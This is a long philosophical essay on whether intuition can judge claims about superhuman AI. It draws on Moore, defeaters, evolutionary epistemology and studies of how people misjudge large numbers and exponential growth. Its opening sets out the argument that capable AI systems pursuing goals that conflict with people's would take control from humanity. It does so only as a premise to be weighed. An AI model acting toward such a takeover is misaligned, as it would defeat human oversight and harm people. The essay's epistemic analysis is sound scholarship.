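# The range within which intuition is reliable, and whether superhuman AI lies outside it

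## What does it mean to say that intuition works only within a range?

Some researchers argue that AI may come to outperform people at nearly everything, and that humans could then lose control of the world. Many who hear this dismiss it because it sounds absurd. Suppose a civil engineer reads the argument in a magazine. It has four steps. Companies will build AI systems more capable than any person. Those systems will pursue goals. The goals will conflict with what people want. Systems that are more capable than people and have conflicting goals will take control away from them. She finds each step likely and cannot name a flaw, but she still rejects the conclusion. She reasons that computer programs do not take over the world, so the argument must contain a mistake.

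A common reply challenges the engineer's sense of absurdity rather than any of the four steps. According to this reply, common sense is reliable at the scales and in the situations that evolution and experience have tested, and minds far smarter than ours lie beyond them. If that is right, she is relying on her intuition where no one has checked its accuracy. The reply depends on where intuition gives right answers, which is a factual question in psychology, and on whether claims about superhuman systems fall outside that area, which is a harder question about AI.

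### The terms of the dispute

An intuition is a judgment that something is true or plausible, made without conscious step-by-step reasoning. An engineer's reaction that a result "can't be right" is an example. Intuitions can change without any new argument. In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a familiar pattern in which a company releases a new model such as GPT-4, people play with it, and many who had not worried about AI become much more worried. He allows that this change can make sense if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon.

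Common sense is the stock of intuitions that most people share about everyday objects, people and events, such as that cups fall when you let go of them and that people resent an insult. Kelly, in *Common Sense as Evidence*, quotes David Lewis's remark that one comes to philosophy "already endowed with a stock of opinions". Lewis thought it was not philosophy's business to undermine or justify these opinions to any great extent.

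A domain of validity is the range of conditions within which a theory, a rule or a way of judging gives acceptably accurate results. For example, treating the ground as flat works for laying out a garden but not for planning a flight from London to Tokyo. The error usually grows gradually, so the edge of the domain depends on how much error the user can accept.

Calibration is the process by which feedback makes judgments match outcomes, or the match itself. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain learns by the next day whether it rained. After some years, it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 percent chance. Evolution can provide slower feedback, since animals that misjudged the height of a drop left fewer descendants. The philosopher Gerhard Vollmer uses "mesocosm" for the middle-sized part of the world to which human perception and intuition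 are adapted.

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans, either in one field (narrow) or in nearly all fields (general, also called superintelligence). Chess programs have been superhuman in the narrow sense for decades. Definitions of the general sense differ in how far a system must exceed humans. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of holes in the standard argument for catastrophe, counts a system as superhuman if it is "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". The reply to the engineer is about minds *far* smarter than ours. The difference matters because a system slightly better than the best human expert is much closer to things people have met than one that exceeds humans as much as humans exceed mice.

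### Running an argument backwards

What the engineer did is respectable enough to have a name. A Moorean shift is the rejection of a premise of a valid argument because the denial of the argument's conclusion is more believable than that premise. (An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true and its conclusion false.) The name comes from the British philosopher G. E. Moore, who used the move against philosophers who doubt that anyone can know about the world outside their own mind. A typical argument for that doubt goes:

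1. If I know that I have hands, then I know that no demon is feeding me the mere illusion of hands.
2. I do not know that no demon is doing this.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

Moore's side keeps the first line and runs the rest in reverse:

1. If I know that I have hands, then I know that no demon is feeding me the mere illusion of hands.
2. I do know that I have hands.
3. So I know that no demon is doing this.

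Both arguments are valid. Logic shows only that a person cannot consistently accept both premises of the first argument and deny its conclusion. Whether to reject a premise or accept the conclusion depends on how believable each premise is compared with the denial of the conclusion.

Moore (1939), in *Proof of an External World*, held up one hand and then the other, said "here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that external things exist. He insisted that this was a rigorous proof because the premise differed from the conclusion, he knew the premise was true, and the conclusion followed from it. He admitted that he could not prove the premise, since that would require proving that he was not dreaming, but he held that people can know things they cannot prove.

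Moore makes the comparison more plainly in another essay, *Four Forms of Scepticism*, which disputes Bertrand Russell's view that nobody knows for certain that "this is a pencil". Moore found four assumptions behind that view: that we do not know such a thing immediately, that it does not follow logically from anything we do know immediately, that our belief in it must therefore rest on analogy or induction, and that nothing resting on these is certain. He agreed with the first three but rejected the fourth, because he was more certain that he knew the thing was a pencil than he was of any one of the four assumptions, let alone all of them together.

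According to probability theory, the doubt about a valid argument's conclusion cannot be larger than the doubts about its premises added together. If the engineer gives each of her four steps a 90 percent chance, her doubts add up to 40 percent, and she must give the conclusion at least 60 percent. If she gives the conclusion only 1 percent, her doubts about the steps must add up to at least 99 percent, so she must give at least one step about 75 percent or less. She doesn't need to know which step is wrong, and she can lower her confidence in all four, but she can't keep giving every step 90 percent while calling the conclusion absurd.

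Thomas Kelly, in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision* (2005), defended a general policy in Moore's spirit, that when a judgment about a particular case conflicts with a general principle, we should keep the judgment and drop the principle. A "Moorean fact" is something a person knows better than the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that Kelly's case against skeptics fails, though judging by its title, skeptics will rarely benefit.

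Science has sometimes overturned common sense, and the usual examples are quantum physics, relativity and the age of the Earth. Defenders of Moore explain this by saying that science has observations to support it, while philosophy has only theory; William Lycan wrote that philosophical intuition "can only throw spitballs". Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, tests this explanation on the belief that two events either happen at the same time or do not, whoever is measuring. Special relativity contradicts that belief. A rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, keeps it by supposing that one state of motion gives the correct answer about what is simultaneous, and no possible experiment can tell the two theories apart. Physicists prefer special relativity because it is simpler. The case against the common-sense belief therefore depends on both the observations and a philosophical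 assumption, that simpler theories deserve more belief. Anyone who accepts relativity on these grounds has let such an assumption outweigh an intuition.

This matters to the engineer because the argument she read is mostly forecast and theory, with few direct observations. On Lycan's view, she might dismiss it for that reason. If Rinard is right, the engineer has to weigh each premise against the strength of her own conviction. Rinard mentions the possible objection that the belief about simultaneity was always weaker than the belief that one has hands. That seems correct, but it does not help the engineer much, because her conviction that programs do not take over the world is a forecast about machines nobody has yet built. It looks much more like the belief about simultaneity than like Moore's belief about his own hand.

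### The argument from range

A Moorean shift is only as good as the intuition that drives it. The common reply to the engineer is aimed there, and it comes to this:

1. Intuition is reliable only where evolution or experience has calibrated it.
2. Claims about minds far smarter than ours lie outside that range.
3. So the seeming absurdity of such claims is little or no evidence against them.

The argument also assumes that an unreliable source provides little evidence, which hardly anyone would dispute. It depends more on the word "only" in the first premise. If intuition is also fairly reliable in some places where it hasn't been tested, just as the flat-ground rule still works in a garden one has never visited, then a claim could lie outside the tested range and its absurdity could still be some evidence against it.

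The second premise is vague because "claims about minds far smarter than ours" covers several sorts of claim. The engineer's first step is about what companies will build, and people have plenty of experience with companies. Her fourth step, about what happens when something more capable than humanity has plans that differ from ours, has no close precedent. So the premise might be true of the fourth step but false of the first.

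### Undercutting an intuition without refuting it

Even if both premises are true, the argument shows less than people sometimes think. Some facts are what the philosopher John Pollock called prima facie reasons, which support a conclusion unless something else gets in the way. For example, that a thing looks red is a prima facie reason to think it is red. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) distinguishes two kinds of discovery that can defeat such a reason. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. You have an undercutting defeater if you learn that red lamps are shining on the thing and that red lamps can make other colors look red. You should then stop inferring that the thing is red, although you have learned nothing to suggest that it is some other color.

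The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives examples of rebuttal and undercutting. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that he has no sheep there. His statement rebuts, or refutes, her belief that she sees a sheep. A factory visitor sees widgets that look red on an assembly line, and the superintendent says that red lights are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. This undercuts the visitor's reason for believing that the widgets are red, though they may well be.

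At best, the argument from range gives us a reason to stop treating the apparent absurdity of an AI takeover as a sign that the claim is false. It gives us no reason to think the claim is true. People easily confuse the two, as if common sense being wrong about relativity supported other claims that common sense rejects, many of which are false.

Undercutting also comes in degrees. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, notes that defeat includes cases where a justification only gets weaker, and the phrase "little or no evidence" in the conclusion allows for that. The strength of the engineer's evidence depends on how much more often false claims strike her as absurd than true ones do. Suppose, with invented figures, that her other evidence gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, and that on familiar ground 90 percent of false claims strike her as absurd but only 5 percent of true ones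 do. The feeling is then 18 times as likely if the claim is false, so she should drop from 20 percent to a little over 1 percent. If the figures on unfamiliar ground are 90 percent and 60 percent, the ratio falls to 1.5, and she should drop only to about 14 percent. If true and false claims strike her as absurd equally often, she should stay at 20 percent. The argument gives her no reason to go above 20 percent, since that number came from her other evidence.

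A reason that has been undercut can be restored by an independent check. In a variant of the factory case, the visitor sees blue widgets under a blue light, carries one out of the light and finds that it is still blue, so the light no longer matters. For intuitions about AI, the equivalent check might be a record of how often such intuitions have been right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case from Alvin Plantinga in which a man is accused of stealing a letter. He had a motive, and a reliable witness places him near the office, but he clearly remembers spending the day alone in the woods. Plantinga thinks the memory is strong enough to defeat the evidence against it without outside help. Someone could say the same of the intuition that an AI takeover is absurd, but this would be hard to defend, because the man is remembering his own recent day, which is something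 memory usually gets right.

### Who disputes which premise

The word "skeptic" is confusing here because the skeptic in Moore's debate doubts common sense, while the skeptic in the AI debate relies on it, as Moore did.

People who make the argument from range accept both premises, and they tend to support the first with the examples from physics. AI skeptics disagree about where the argument fails. Some dispute the first premise because they think common sense carries over to new cases better than the argument allows, or that people can reliably sense when a long chain of clever reasoning has gone wrong. Others grant that intuition has limits but dispute the second premise. They argue that a superhuman system would still be a machine in a building, with owners and a need for electricity, and that people have a lot of experience with machines, buildings and owners. A skeptic can also accept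 the whole argument and still reject the takeover claim with a Moorean shift, by judging the claim improbable on grounds other than its sounding absurd.

The second premise is also a problem for people alarmed about superhuman AI, since they too have intuitions about what very capable minds would do. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who hoped to build a benevolent general intelligence, raised this in a dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that warned of the dangers. The forum post *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* discusses his complaint. Goertzel said his opponents strongly believed what he called the Scary Idea, but their arguments supported only the weaker claim that superhuman AI "might plausibly kill everyone". He said he was in the same position, since he felt sure that his own system could reach human-level intelligence and turn out well,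 but could argue only that this was plausible.

The post proposes that onlookers weigh each side's intuitions by their likely reliability, asking what kind of thinking produced them, how many people share them and how accurate each person's earlier intuitions were. One commenter pointed out that this is hard to do for intuitions about AI. A mathematician's trained intuition rests on years of work with similar problems, but in 2012, when the discussion took place, there was little actual AI to check anyone's intuitions against.

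## Did evolution fit human thinking to a middle range of scales?

The idea that human intuition has a limited range predates the debate about AI. It began as a reply to the philosopher Immanuel Kant. In 1941 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* that the basic forms of human thought are adaptations, just as hooves and fins are.

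### Kant's categories as inherited organs

Kant argued that people must already think in terms of space, time and cause before they can experience anything, so they cannot have learned to do so from experience. He called these forms of thought a priori, meaning prior to experience. In his view, they hold without exception for everything people experience, but people can learn nothing from them about the world as it is in itself.

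Lorenz agreed that each person has these forms before any experience, but he asked where they came from. A foal's hooves suit the steppe before the foal is born because the ground shaped the hoof over many generations, not the other way round. Lorenz argued that the human sense of space, time and cause likewise precedes any individual's experience but was shaped over the long history of the species. These forms of thought, which he called "inherited working hypotheses", therefore carry information about the world, just as the shape of a fin carries information about water.

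This account gives reason both to trust such hypotheses and to doubt them, because an organ only has to be good enough for survival. Lorenz compared the mind to the screen of dots that newspapers used to print photographs. The picture looks fine at a glance but breaks up into dots under a magnifying glass. He thought physics had reached the dots. The ordinary notions of space, cause and substance had served people well in the struggle to survive, he wrote, but they break down at the scale of the atom.

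He also studied animals whose limits people can see from outside. A water shrew in new surroundings creeps along, sniffing and feeling its way, until it has memorized a path and can run it fast. If the path loops back close to itself, the shrew does not notice and keeps running the whole loop, whereas a sewer rat soon finds the short cut. The shrew's method still suits it, because it sees poorly and would lose more time and energy groping along a straight line than it loses on the detour.

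No one can watch human thinking from above in the same way, so Lorenz argued by analogy with microscopes. Every weak lens has a limit to the detail it can show, so the strongest lens presumably has one too, even if there is no better lens to reveal it. The analogy gives some reason to think that human thought has limits, but it does not show where they are.

### From Lorenz to the mesocosm

The American psychologist Donald Campbell named this field evolutionary epistemology in 1974 (epistemology is the study of knowledge). He refused the title of founder because he thought the idea had "sprung up all over for a hundred years or more", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*. Campbell saw a strong likeness between natural selection, learning by trial and error, and the philosopher Karl Popper's picture of science as a series of guesses that scientists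 try to refute. On this view, a living fish is something like a guess about how to live in water that has not yet been refuted.

A guess can survive without being correct, however. Gontier and Bradie, in *Acquiring Knowledge on Species-Specific Biorealities*, point out that a species may last merely because food is plentiful, then die out when food runs short or a competitor arrives. Similarly, a habit of thought that has never caused trouble may be correct, or it may never have been used where being wrong mattered.

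Vollmer developed evolutionary epistemology, which he called an old idea but a young discipline, in a 1975 German book and a 1984 chapter, *Mesocosm and Objective Knowledge*. Each kind of creature has its own mesocosm, which Łepko, in *From Mesocosmos To Cosmos*, treats as its niche, both in where it lives and in what it can know. People cannot see the bacteria on their skin or the molecules in a table. A bacterium has no eyes or brain, but it exchanges chemical signals with skin and gets deep inside the table's wood.

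Rough bounds for the human mesocosm follow from what people without instruments can see, lift, outrun and live through:

- Lengths run from about a millimeter to some tens of kilometers.
- Times run from about a tenth of a second to several decades.
- Masses run from about a gram to a few tons.
- Speeds run from standing still to a galloping horse, or about 20 meters per second.

Atoms are about ten million times smaller than the smallest of these lengths, and light is about fifteen million times faster than the horse. So the best-known cases where physics contradicts common sense are far outside the bounds, even if a bound is moved by a factor of ten.

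The biologist Richard Dawkins calls the same region "Middle World". In *The God Delusion* (2006) he adds a bound on probability, since in Middle World the very improbable "could be safely treated as impossible". A person who lives for 70 years lives about 25,000 days. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to her each day, the chance that it ever does is about 2.5 percent, so she will usually lose nothing by ignoring it.

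In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross accept that evolution favored skill with medium-sized objects and with other people. But they write that skill in working out the large-scale or small-scale structure of the world "was of no relevance to our ancestors' reproductive fitness" (quoted in Cian Dorr's review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). They conclude that philosophers who defend theories about the ultimate nature of reality by appealing to intuition have no reason to expect those theories to be true.

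### The bound on complexity

An AI system sits in a building that people can walk around. Its chips have parts that are too small to see and switch too quickly to follow, but the same is true of a pocket calculator, and few people find a calculator hard to believe in. If a superhuman mind lies outside the mesocosm, the reason is probably its complexity. Complexity is therefore the most important bound for the engineer who finds an AI takeover absurd, but it is also the hardest to state because it has no agreed unit.

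One natural measure of scale is the number of parts in a system and how many of them affect one another. Without tools, people can understand only systems with fairly few interacting parts. *The end of science* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives the example of the climate, which scientists study with mathematical models and computers because no scientist could model it in their head.

But the number of parts in a system doesn't alone determine whether intuition about it is reliable. A human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells, yet people predict one another fairly well by ignoring the nerve cells and asking what the other person wants and believes. Ancestors who misjudged a rival or an ally could suffer badly for it, so selection could favor those who judged well. The climate offered no such shortcut, or none that early humans needed. Whether intuition is reliable for a system therefore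 seems to depend on whether people have a good shortcut for it. It is an open question whether the shortcut for human minds still works on minds far more capable than any human's.

This bound also has less evidence behind it than the others. Lorenz took his examples of failure from atomic physics, and the other standard examples concern very high speeds or very long times, so they show little about complexity. Someone who can't picture an electron may still be good at judging how a clever stranger will behave. The claim that intuition about minds has a limit depends mostly on a general argument about how natural selection works.

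### Why selection would make judgment accurate only in places

The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection makes a kind of judgment more accurate only where mistakes cost offspring.
2. Our ancestors' mistakes about atoms, galaxies and other remote things cost them no offspring.
3. So selection did not make human judgment accurate about such things.
4. If human judgment is accurate there anyway, that is luck.

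A simple model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* makes the first step exact. An animal faces a world with two possible states and has two possible responses. Suppose that the states are "snake in the grass" and "no snake", and that the responses are to jump back or to walk on. The animal has an imperfect detector for snakes. Let *p* be the chance that a patch of grass hides a snake, *h* the chance that the detector reacts to a real snake, and *f* the chance that it reacts when there is none. Let *M* be the harm from treading on a snake and *J* the cost of a needless jump. In this notation, an animal that obeys the detector does better than one that always walks on if

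*h* × *p* × *M* > *f* × (1 − *p*) × *J*.

The left side is the average harm that the detector prevents, and the right side is the average harm that its false alarms cause. Suppose one patch in a hundred hides a snake, a bite does 200 units of harm, and a needless jump does 1. A detector that catches 95 percent of snakes and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of safe patches prevents 1.9 units of harm per patch and causes about 0.2, so selection will favor it.

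If the two states make no difference to the animal's survival or offspring, as with whether solid objects are mostly empty space, then *M* is zero. The left side is therefore also zero, and even the sharpest detector gives the animal no advantage. The model also leaves out the brain tissue and food that a real detector needs. Boudry and colleagues attribute a similar point to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks it would have been wasteful for our ancestors to evolve the brainpower to understand the universe at large if they could reproduce without it.

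The fourth step is the weak point, because the brain does not have a separate detector for each fact. Its skills carry over to new cases, and they carry over better when the new case resembles the old ones. People can read traffic lights, for example, with eyes that evolved for finding fruit and avoiding predators. That ability was not selected for, but it is not luck either. The argument therefore supports less confidence in intuition about cases unlike those our ancestors faced, by an amount that depends on the case.

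### Is an intuition more than a premise?

Dorr doubts that philosophers use intuition as a special method. He argues that when a philosopher writes "intuitively" before a claim, she is usually just asserting the claim and signaling that she will not argue for it, much as if she had written "it seems to me that". If he is right, there is no special method for evolutionary biology to discredit, and a critic should explain what is wrong with the claim itself.

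Dorr illustrates this with a statue that someone made this morning from an older lump of clay. One can argue that the statue and the lump are two different things in the same place, since the lump existed yesterday and the statue did not. Ladyman and Ross have a rule that would exclude this argument for not helping to connect scientific theories. Dorr objects that someone who believes the premises and sees what follows from them needs to know which premise to give up, and the rule does not identify one. He adds that the evolutionary worry has little force for matters as mundane as when a statue came into being.

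Much of this is right, and it rules out a lazy form of the argument from range that dismisses a belief just by calling it "mere intuition". But Dorr's point is about how people use the word "intuition". The engineer judges that programs do not take over the world, and learning where she got that judgment can still undercut it, whatever she calls it. Vollmer or Lorenz could accept Dorr's remark about mundane matters. The remark leaves open how mundane the engineer's premise is, since her premise covers both programs like those she uses every day and programs unlike any she has met.

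### Does selection favor truth even at everyday scales?

The snake model also implies that selection will favor a detector that is wrong more often if its mistakes do less harm. The detector described above is right about 80 percent of the time. A second detector that gives false alarms in only 5 percent of safe patches but misses 30 percent of snakes is right about 95 percent of the time. Yet an animal with the second detector loses about 0.65 units per patch to mistakes, compared with 0.3 for the first, because the second misses more snakes.

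The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman takes this idea further. In computer simulations, he and his colleagues let creatures that perceive the true amount of a resource compete with creatures that perceive only how much it will benefit them. Under many conditions, the second kind drives the first to extinction. Hoffman concludes that human perception is like the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine without resembling anything inside it. If he is right, even in the middle range intuition may give answers that are useful but not true.

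The usual reply, which the philosophers Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins have defended, is that true beliefs about everyday matters help creatures survive. Boudry and colleagues cite them for the view that people should expect to find the natural world intelligible, since their ancestors' survival depended on understanding it. One reason to agree is that people use the same belief for many purposes. A creature that only drinks from a river could manage with a signal that means "good", but one that also fishes in the river, wades across it and hides behind it from enemies needs to know where it is and how deep it is. Even the jumpy snake detector, though biased, tracks the facts to some extent. It reacts almost five times as often to a snake as to empty grass, and it could not save lives if its reactions had no connection with snakes.

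Evolutionary arguments against intuition also face a problem of self-defeat. Some philosophers who deny that ordinary objects such as trees exist argue that evolution would have made people believe in trees whether or not there were any, so the belief has no support. Bagwell (2021), in *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking*, replies that the evidence for evolution consists of beliefs about ordinary objects. Biologists explain the beaks of the Galápagos finches by observing birds, beaks, seeds and islands. If nobody has good reason to believe in such things, nobody has good reason to believe the theory of evolution, which the argument relies on.

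These philosophers can try to restate biology without birds, in terms of tiny partless things "arranged finch-wise". Bagwell answers that the restated theory would not be general enough to explain how human perception evolved. Hoffman faces a similar difficulty, though his conclusion is different. He could say that he needs only the abstract mathematics of selection, but the evidence that it applies to human ancestors comes from fossils and living animals that people have looked at.

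People who think evolution fitted human thinking to a mesocosm, or middle range of scales, avoid this problem as long as they claim only that intuition fails far outside that range. Their argument from evolution requires ordinary perception to work fairly well within it.

### Do minds mirror an environment at all?

Some evolutionary epistemologists reject the idea that the mind fits a fixed world. They object to adaptationism, the view that natural selection directly produced nearly every feature of an organism. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin named and criticized this view in 1979. Many traits are neutral, harmful or side effects of something else. The human throat, for example, makes speech possible but also makes choking easier. The mind is a harder case, because brains leave few fossils and it is often unclear whether an ability is an adaptation, or for what.

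Organisms also change the world that selects them. According to Gontier and Bradie, early cyanobacteria produced 90 percent of the oxygen in the air as waste, and later animals had to live with it. They conclude that each species builds its own "bioreality", and that it is a mistake to ask whether a species' knowledge matches a stable outside world.

Most of this does not undermine the argument from range, which requires only that human judgments work under some conditions and fail under others. Gontier and Bradie accept that the laws of physics and chemistry constrain every bioreality, and they describe the human one as a mesocosm. Lorenz wrote that the mind's fit to the world is only sufficient for practical purposes, and he never claimed it was exact. He thought that when very different species have ways of dealing with the same regularity in nature, the case that the regularity is real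 becomes stronger, as it does when independent witnesses give roughly the same account.

The objection does weaken the claim that intuition could be accurate outside the ancestral range only by luck. People can learn calculus, although no one's ancestors had more children because they could do it. If many mental abilities are side effects of evolution, abilities that work outside the ancestral range may be common. People also grow up learning to deal with the machines, companies and governments that humans have created. This individual experience calibrates their intuitions over years rather than hundreds of generations. Evolution alone therefore cannot determine the range in which intuition is reliable.

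### Knowledge beyond what people can picture

The remaining objection is that knowledge can extend beyond the limits of intuition. Boudry and colleagues raise it against the "new mysterians", philosophers who infer from the origins of the human brain that humans will never be able to answer some questions. One of them, Colin McGinn, thinks they will never be able to explain how the brain produces consciousness.

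Boudry and colleagues separate two kinds of failure. People may be unable to form an accurate theory of some part of the world, or they may have an accurate theory and be unable to grasp it intuitively. The tesseract, a four-dimensional cube, is an example of the second. Mathematicians can work out how many corners, edges and faces it has and what its shadow looks like in three dimensions, but perhaps none of them can picture it the way anyone can picture an ordinary cube. Likewise, satellite navigation relies on the theory of curved space-time, though nobody can imagine such curvature as easily as a falling apple.

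Instruments, mathematics and collaboration help people understand things beyond what they can imagine. Instruments make X-rays and ultrasound visible or audible. Mathematics lets people calculate what they cannot picture. Collaboration lets a group know things that no member knows alone. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists found in 2012 with a huge accelerator, but the scientific community does.

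Boudry and colleagues illustrate how easily one can underestimate such help by imagining alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens observe that humans have only ever dealt with slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and predict that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics unless their biology changes. Their premise, the mesocosm thesis, is true, but their prediction is false, because physicists now use both theories and human biology has hardly changed since then.

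Intuition can also improve. It once seemed absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill people, but few educated people feel that way now. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics even for simple results, while experts can often tell that an answer is wrong before they can say why. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect the limits of understanding to feel like a swamp, where each step takes more effort but no particular step is impossible.

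The aliens' mistake counts against the argument that superhuman minds lie outside the mesocosm, so we can know nothing about them. It gives less support to the argument the engineer read in her magazine. Beginners in quantum mechanics have good reason to trust calculations they cannot picture, because the theory's predictions have matched measurements with extreme accuracy, but the four steps of the magazine's argument have no such record.

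## What happens to judgment when numbers become very large or growth very fast?

If evolution fitted human judgment to middle-sized things, people should misjudge quantities their ancestors never had to deal with. Large numbers and fast growth are convenient tests of this because anyone can calculate the right answer and see how far off people's estimates are.

### Placing a million on a line

On a one-meter line that runs from one thousand at the left end to one billion at the right, one million belongs only about a millimeter from the left end, because a billion is a thousand millions.

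In 2013 the psychologists David Landy, Noah Silbert and Aleah Goldin gave American adults tasks of this kind. About half did fairly well, according to Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, but about 35 percent treated "million", "billion" and "trillion" as evenly spaced. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise* reports that 40 percent of people placed numbers too far to the right on the line from a thousand to a billion, for example by putting a million near the middle, where 500 million belongs.

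The people who placed a million halfway between a thousand and a billion were not using a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. A million is the midpoint on that scale, but these people spaced numbers evenly within the millions. They would put 500 million about three quarters of the way along the line, whereas on a logarithmic scale it belongs 95 percent of the way along. The mistake seems to come from the number words. Many people compared 2 million with 800 million correctly but treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical. Size alone can't explain this difference, because early humans had no use for 800 million either.

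Chesney and Matthews (2013), in *Knowledge on the line*, took numbers that adults normally place well and produced a similar error just by writing them in an unfamiliar notation. Familiarity can also help with enormous quantities. The astronomer Priyamvada Natarajan told Nautilus that she probably has a better sense of the mass of the sun than of an ounce. That is only her impression, but it fits the idea that people are good at judging units they work with, whatever their size.

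### Growth that multiplies

Suppose a quantity doubles every seven months, which is about the rate researchers have measured for some AI abilities. After 42 months it has doubled six times and is 2⁶ = 64 times as large. Someone who sees the first increase and assumes the quantity will grow by the same amount every seven months expects it to be only 7 times as large.

| Months | Doubling each time | Adding the first increase each time |
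|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 4 | 3 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 28 | 16 | 5 |
| 35 | 32 | 6 |
| 42 | 64 | 7 |

The two methods agree at seven months and differ only a little at fourteen. At 42 months, addition gives a figure that is too low by a factor of nine, and at 84 months by a factor of more than 300. A person who makes only short forecasts could therefore use addition for years without noticing anything wrong.

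The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment on forecasting exponential growth in 1975. In experiments of this kind, people see five yearly values, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and estimate a later value without calculating. For this series, the correct value five years after the last one shown is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of the participants in the 1975 experiment gave less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

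These people were not simply adding, however. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe their answers with a formula. If the true series multiplies by *e*^*b* each year, where *e* is about 2.72 and *b* sets the speed of growth, people continue it as if it multiplied by

*α* × *e*^(*βb*).

Here *α* is a general willingness to give large numbers, and it was usually 1 or slightly more. *β* is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. For most people it was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the series above, *b* is 1, so the true values multiply by about 2.72 each year. Someone with an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.2 multiplies by only about 1.22 and reaches roughly 400 instead of 22,000. People who worked year by year were right to multiply by the same number at every step, but the number they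 used was too low.

Seeing more data did not improve people's estimates of exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven values covering the same stretch of growth. The students who saw seven values gave estimates about a third as large as those of students who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this because they thought people judge growth by the differences between neighboring values, which are smaller when more values cover the same stretch. Someone who follows a process closely may therefore expect less growth than someone who checks it occasionally, though the students read printed numbers rather than watching growth happen.

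People predicted growth better when the series was inverted so that it fell instead of rising. A rising crime rate, for example, can be shown as a falling average time between crimes. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave falling series to students in Utrecht, the best quarter predicted correctly, and the median student took more than half of the rate into account.

### Guessing the course of an epidemic

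The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists repeat these tests with growth that mattered to the participants. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, the guesses rose in almost a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7 percent, although the news had covered the real figures all week.

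In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that the virus spreads faster each day and that US cases were doubling every three days. The explanation reduced the error but did not remove it. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Participants who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173 percent higher than those who guessed in one step. In both studies, participants who got help were also more willing to support social distancing.

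In the older experiments, working in steps made no difference to how much of the growth rate people used, probably because they had to infer the rate from the numbers, whereas the Americans in 2020 already knew it. Small steps seem to help people apply a growth rate but not work it out.

Describing the same growth differently also changes people's estimates. In the scenario of *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, a country's cases grow by 26 percent a day, from 974 to about a million in 30 days. *Intuition and exponential growth* compares people who were told this daily rate with people who were told the equivalent doubling time of three days. In the daily-rate group, 90 percent showed the bias and the median estimate was 15,000, compared with 67 percent and 256,000 in the doubling-time group. Doubling times clearly helped, but most people's estimates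 were still far too low.

People make similar errors with graphs. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones. The error was smaller on logarithmic graphs and among people who knew more mathematics. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 participants during the pandemic, also reports severe underestimates on ordinary graphs and more accurate estimates on logarithmic ones.

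All this concerns what follows if growth continues, not whether it will. The United States passed 100,000 confirmed cases on March 27, 2020, and had about half a million two weeks later. Steady doubling every three days would have given about 2.5 million. A participant in the third study who guessed low may have underestimated the effect of repeated doubling, or may have expected people to stay home. Someone who doubts an AI forecast because she expects growth to slow is not making the error that Wagenaar and Sagaria found.

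### Saving 2,000 birds or 200,000

People can also ignore a number altogether. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia how much their households would pay for wire-net covers to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in oil-contaminated ponds. Each shopper read that the covers would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The researchers removed protest answers, answers without a number and implausibly large sums, which left 855 answers.

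| Birds saved | Usable answers | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. On average, households were willing to pay 4 cents per bird to save 2,000 birds and less than a twentieth of a cent per bird to save 200,000. Economists call this scope insensitivity, meaning that the amount people will pay hardly changes with the size of what they are paying for.

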